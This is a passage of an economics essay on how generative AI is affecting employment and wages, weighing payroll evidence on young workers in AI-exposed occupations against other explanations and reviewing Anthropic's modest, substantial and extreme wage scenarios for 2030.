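Freelancers agree on a new price for each project, so their earnings should react sooner than salaries. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied an online marketplace after the release of ChatGPT. Freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs and earned about 5 percent less. Earnings per job therefore fell by roughly 3 percent, which could reflect lower prices or smaller projects. These figures come from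 a time when AI could finish almost none of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Task-based models also predict higher pay in work that AI cannot do, but the payroll data show no such advantage yet for less exposed jobs. The many young workers who have moved into these jobs may be helping to hold pay down. If pay rises for electricians and construction workers, part of the cause will be demand from building data centers. That demand could disappear when the building stops, so the pay rise would be weak evidence of a lasting shift toward human work.

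### Other explanations for the gap

Exposure to AI is an estimate, and the available measures disagree. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations have high potential exposure but low actual use. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how much firms over-hired during the pandemic or how easily people can work from home. Company announcements add little evidence, because executives would rather blame AI for layoffs than admit they hired too many people.

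Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and advertised vacancies in exposed occupations were already falling that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

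| Occupations made comparable in | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Controlling for education halves the gap. The smaller figure is the better estimate if the pandemic harmed recent graduates' skills, but it leaves out part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent graduates.

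The timing fits AI better than it fits a return to normal after the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. By November 2022 it had fallen 13 points, reversing the pandemic boom. The other 17 points came afterward, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure is consistent with no gap. The payroll sample includes few very small firms and overrepresents exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration,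 and partly to revised survey weights. They do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

### Why a small average effect fits several theories

AI is used in so little of the economy's work that none of the theories predicts a large change in average wages yet. Suppose AI is used in 1.4 percent of people's work, replaces people in half of that and assists them in the other half, and raises productivity by 35 percent wherever people use it. In a task-based model with an elasticity between tasks of 1 and a labor share of 60 percent, the average wage is then about 0.45 percent lower if the capital stock has not grown, and about 0.4 percent higher once capital has fully adjusted. The rise in inflation since 2025 has changed real pay by more than either amount.

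A small rise in wages would also fit the neoclassical model with weak substitution and the early stages of Korinek and Suh's model. Marx expected unemployment to hold wages down, but the payroll data show no general loss of jobs. The data may miss some losses because they cover a fixed set of surviving firms, which tend to grow faster than the economy. Still, a surplus of young job seekers in a few occupations is much smaller than the mass unemployment Marx had in mind.

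The differences between workers are more informative than the average. A model with one kind of labor and one kind of capital cannot represent a technology that lowers the employment of young support agents but does not affect that of their older colleagues. A task-based model can, because AI can take over the tasks that beginners do and support those that need experience. A neoclassical model could also reproduce the pattern if it treated young and experienced workers as separate inputs, with AI a close substitute only for the young. The pattern is therefore evidence against the simplest neoclassical model but does not rule out richer ones.

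### Anthropic's wage scenarios

In September 2026, Anthropic published economic scenarios that translate assumptions about AI into paths for wages. Anthropic sells AI and gains if customers and investors expect AI to transform the economy, although the paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios and AI changes very little in one of them. The model separates workers in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, from all others. The table gives the results for 2030, with wages and GDP relative to an economy without AI.

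| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Return on capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

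In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by almost 10 percent, but so many people lose their jobs that workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all of the gain in GDP goes to owners of capital.

The evidence so far looks most like the modest scenario, since employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown only about 2 percent less than the average. But this is weak evidence about which scenario will come true, because all three start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. AI's share of work is a better early signal. To get from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to the scenarios' 2030 values, it would have to grow by an average of about 35 percent a year in the modest scenario, 85 percent in the substantial one and 140 percent in the extreme one.

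Whether the average wage rises depends on how fast capital grows relative to automation. In Anthropic's baseline, a 1 percent rise in what capital earns before depreciation increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If the supply increased by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If owners supplied any amount of capital at today's return, the wage would be 30.1 percent higher. Anthropic chose a fairly high value because, it argues, firms can build computing equipment within a year or two and finance it from all over the world.

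Wages alone can also misrepresent how much harm AI does. Anthropic's baseline assumes that half of the gap between the current cognitive wage and the one that would clear the market closes each year. If pay adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, their wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. The payroll data, with flat pay and less hiring of young workers, look more like slow adjustment, so the extreme scenario should show up in hiring before wages.

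The large raises outside cognitive work depend on the assumption in Anthropic's model that robotics will not advance rapidly, which may not hold until 2030. Construction workers and electricians in the model therefore face no competition from machines. But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. If results like these carry over to real workplaces within a few years, displaced office workers would be moving into jobs that machines were also becoming able to do.
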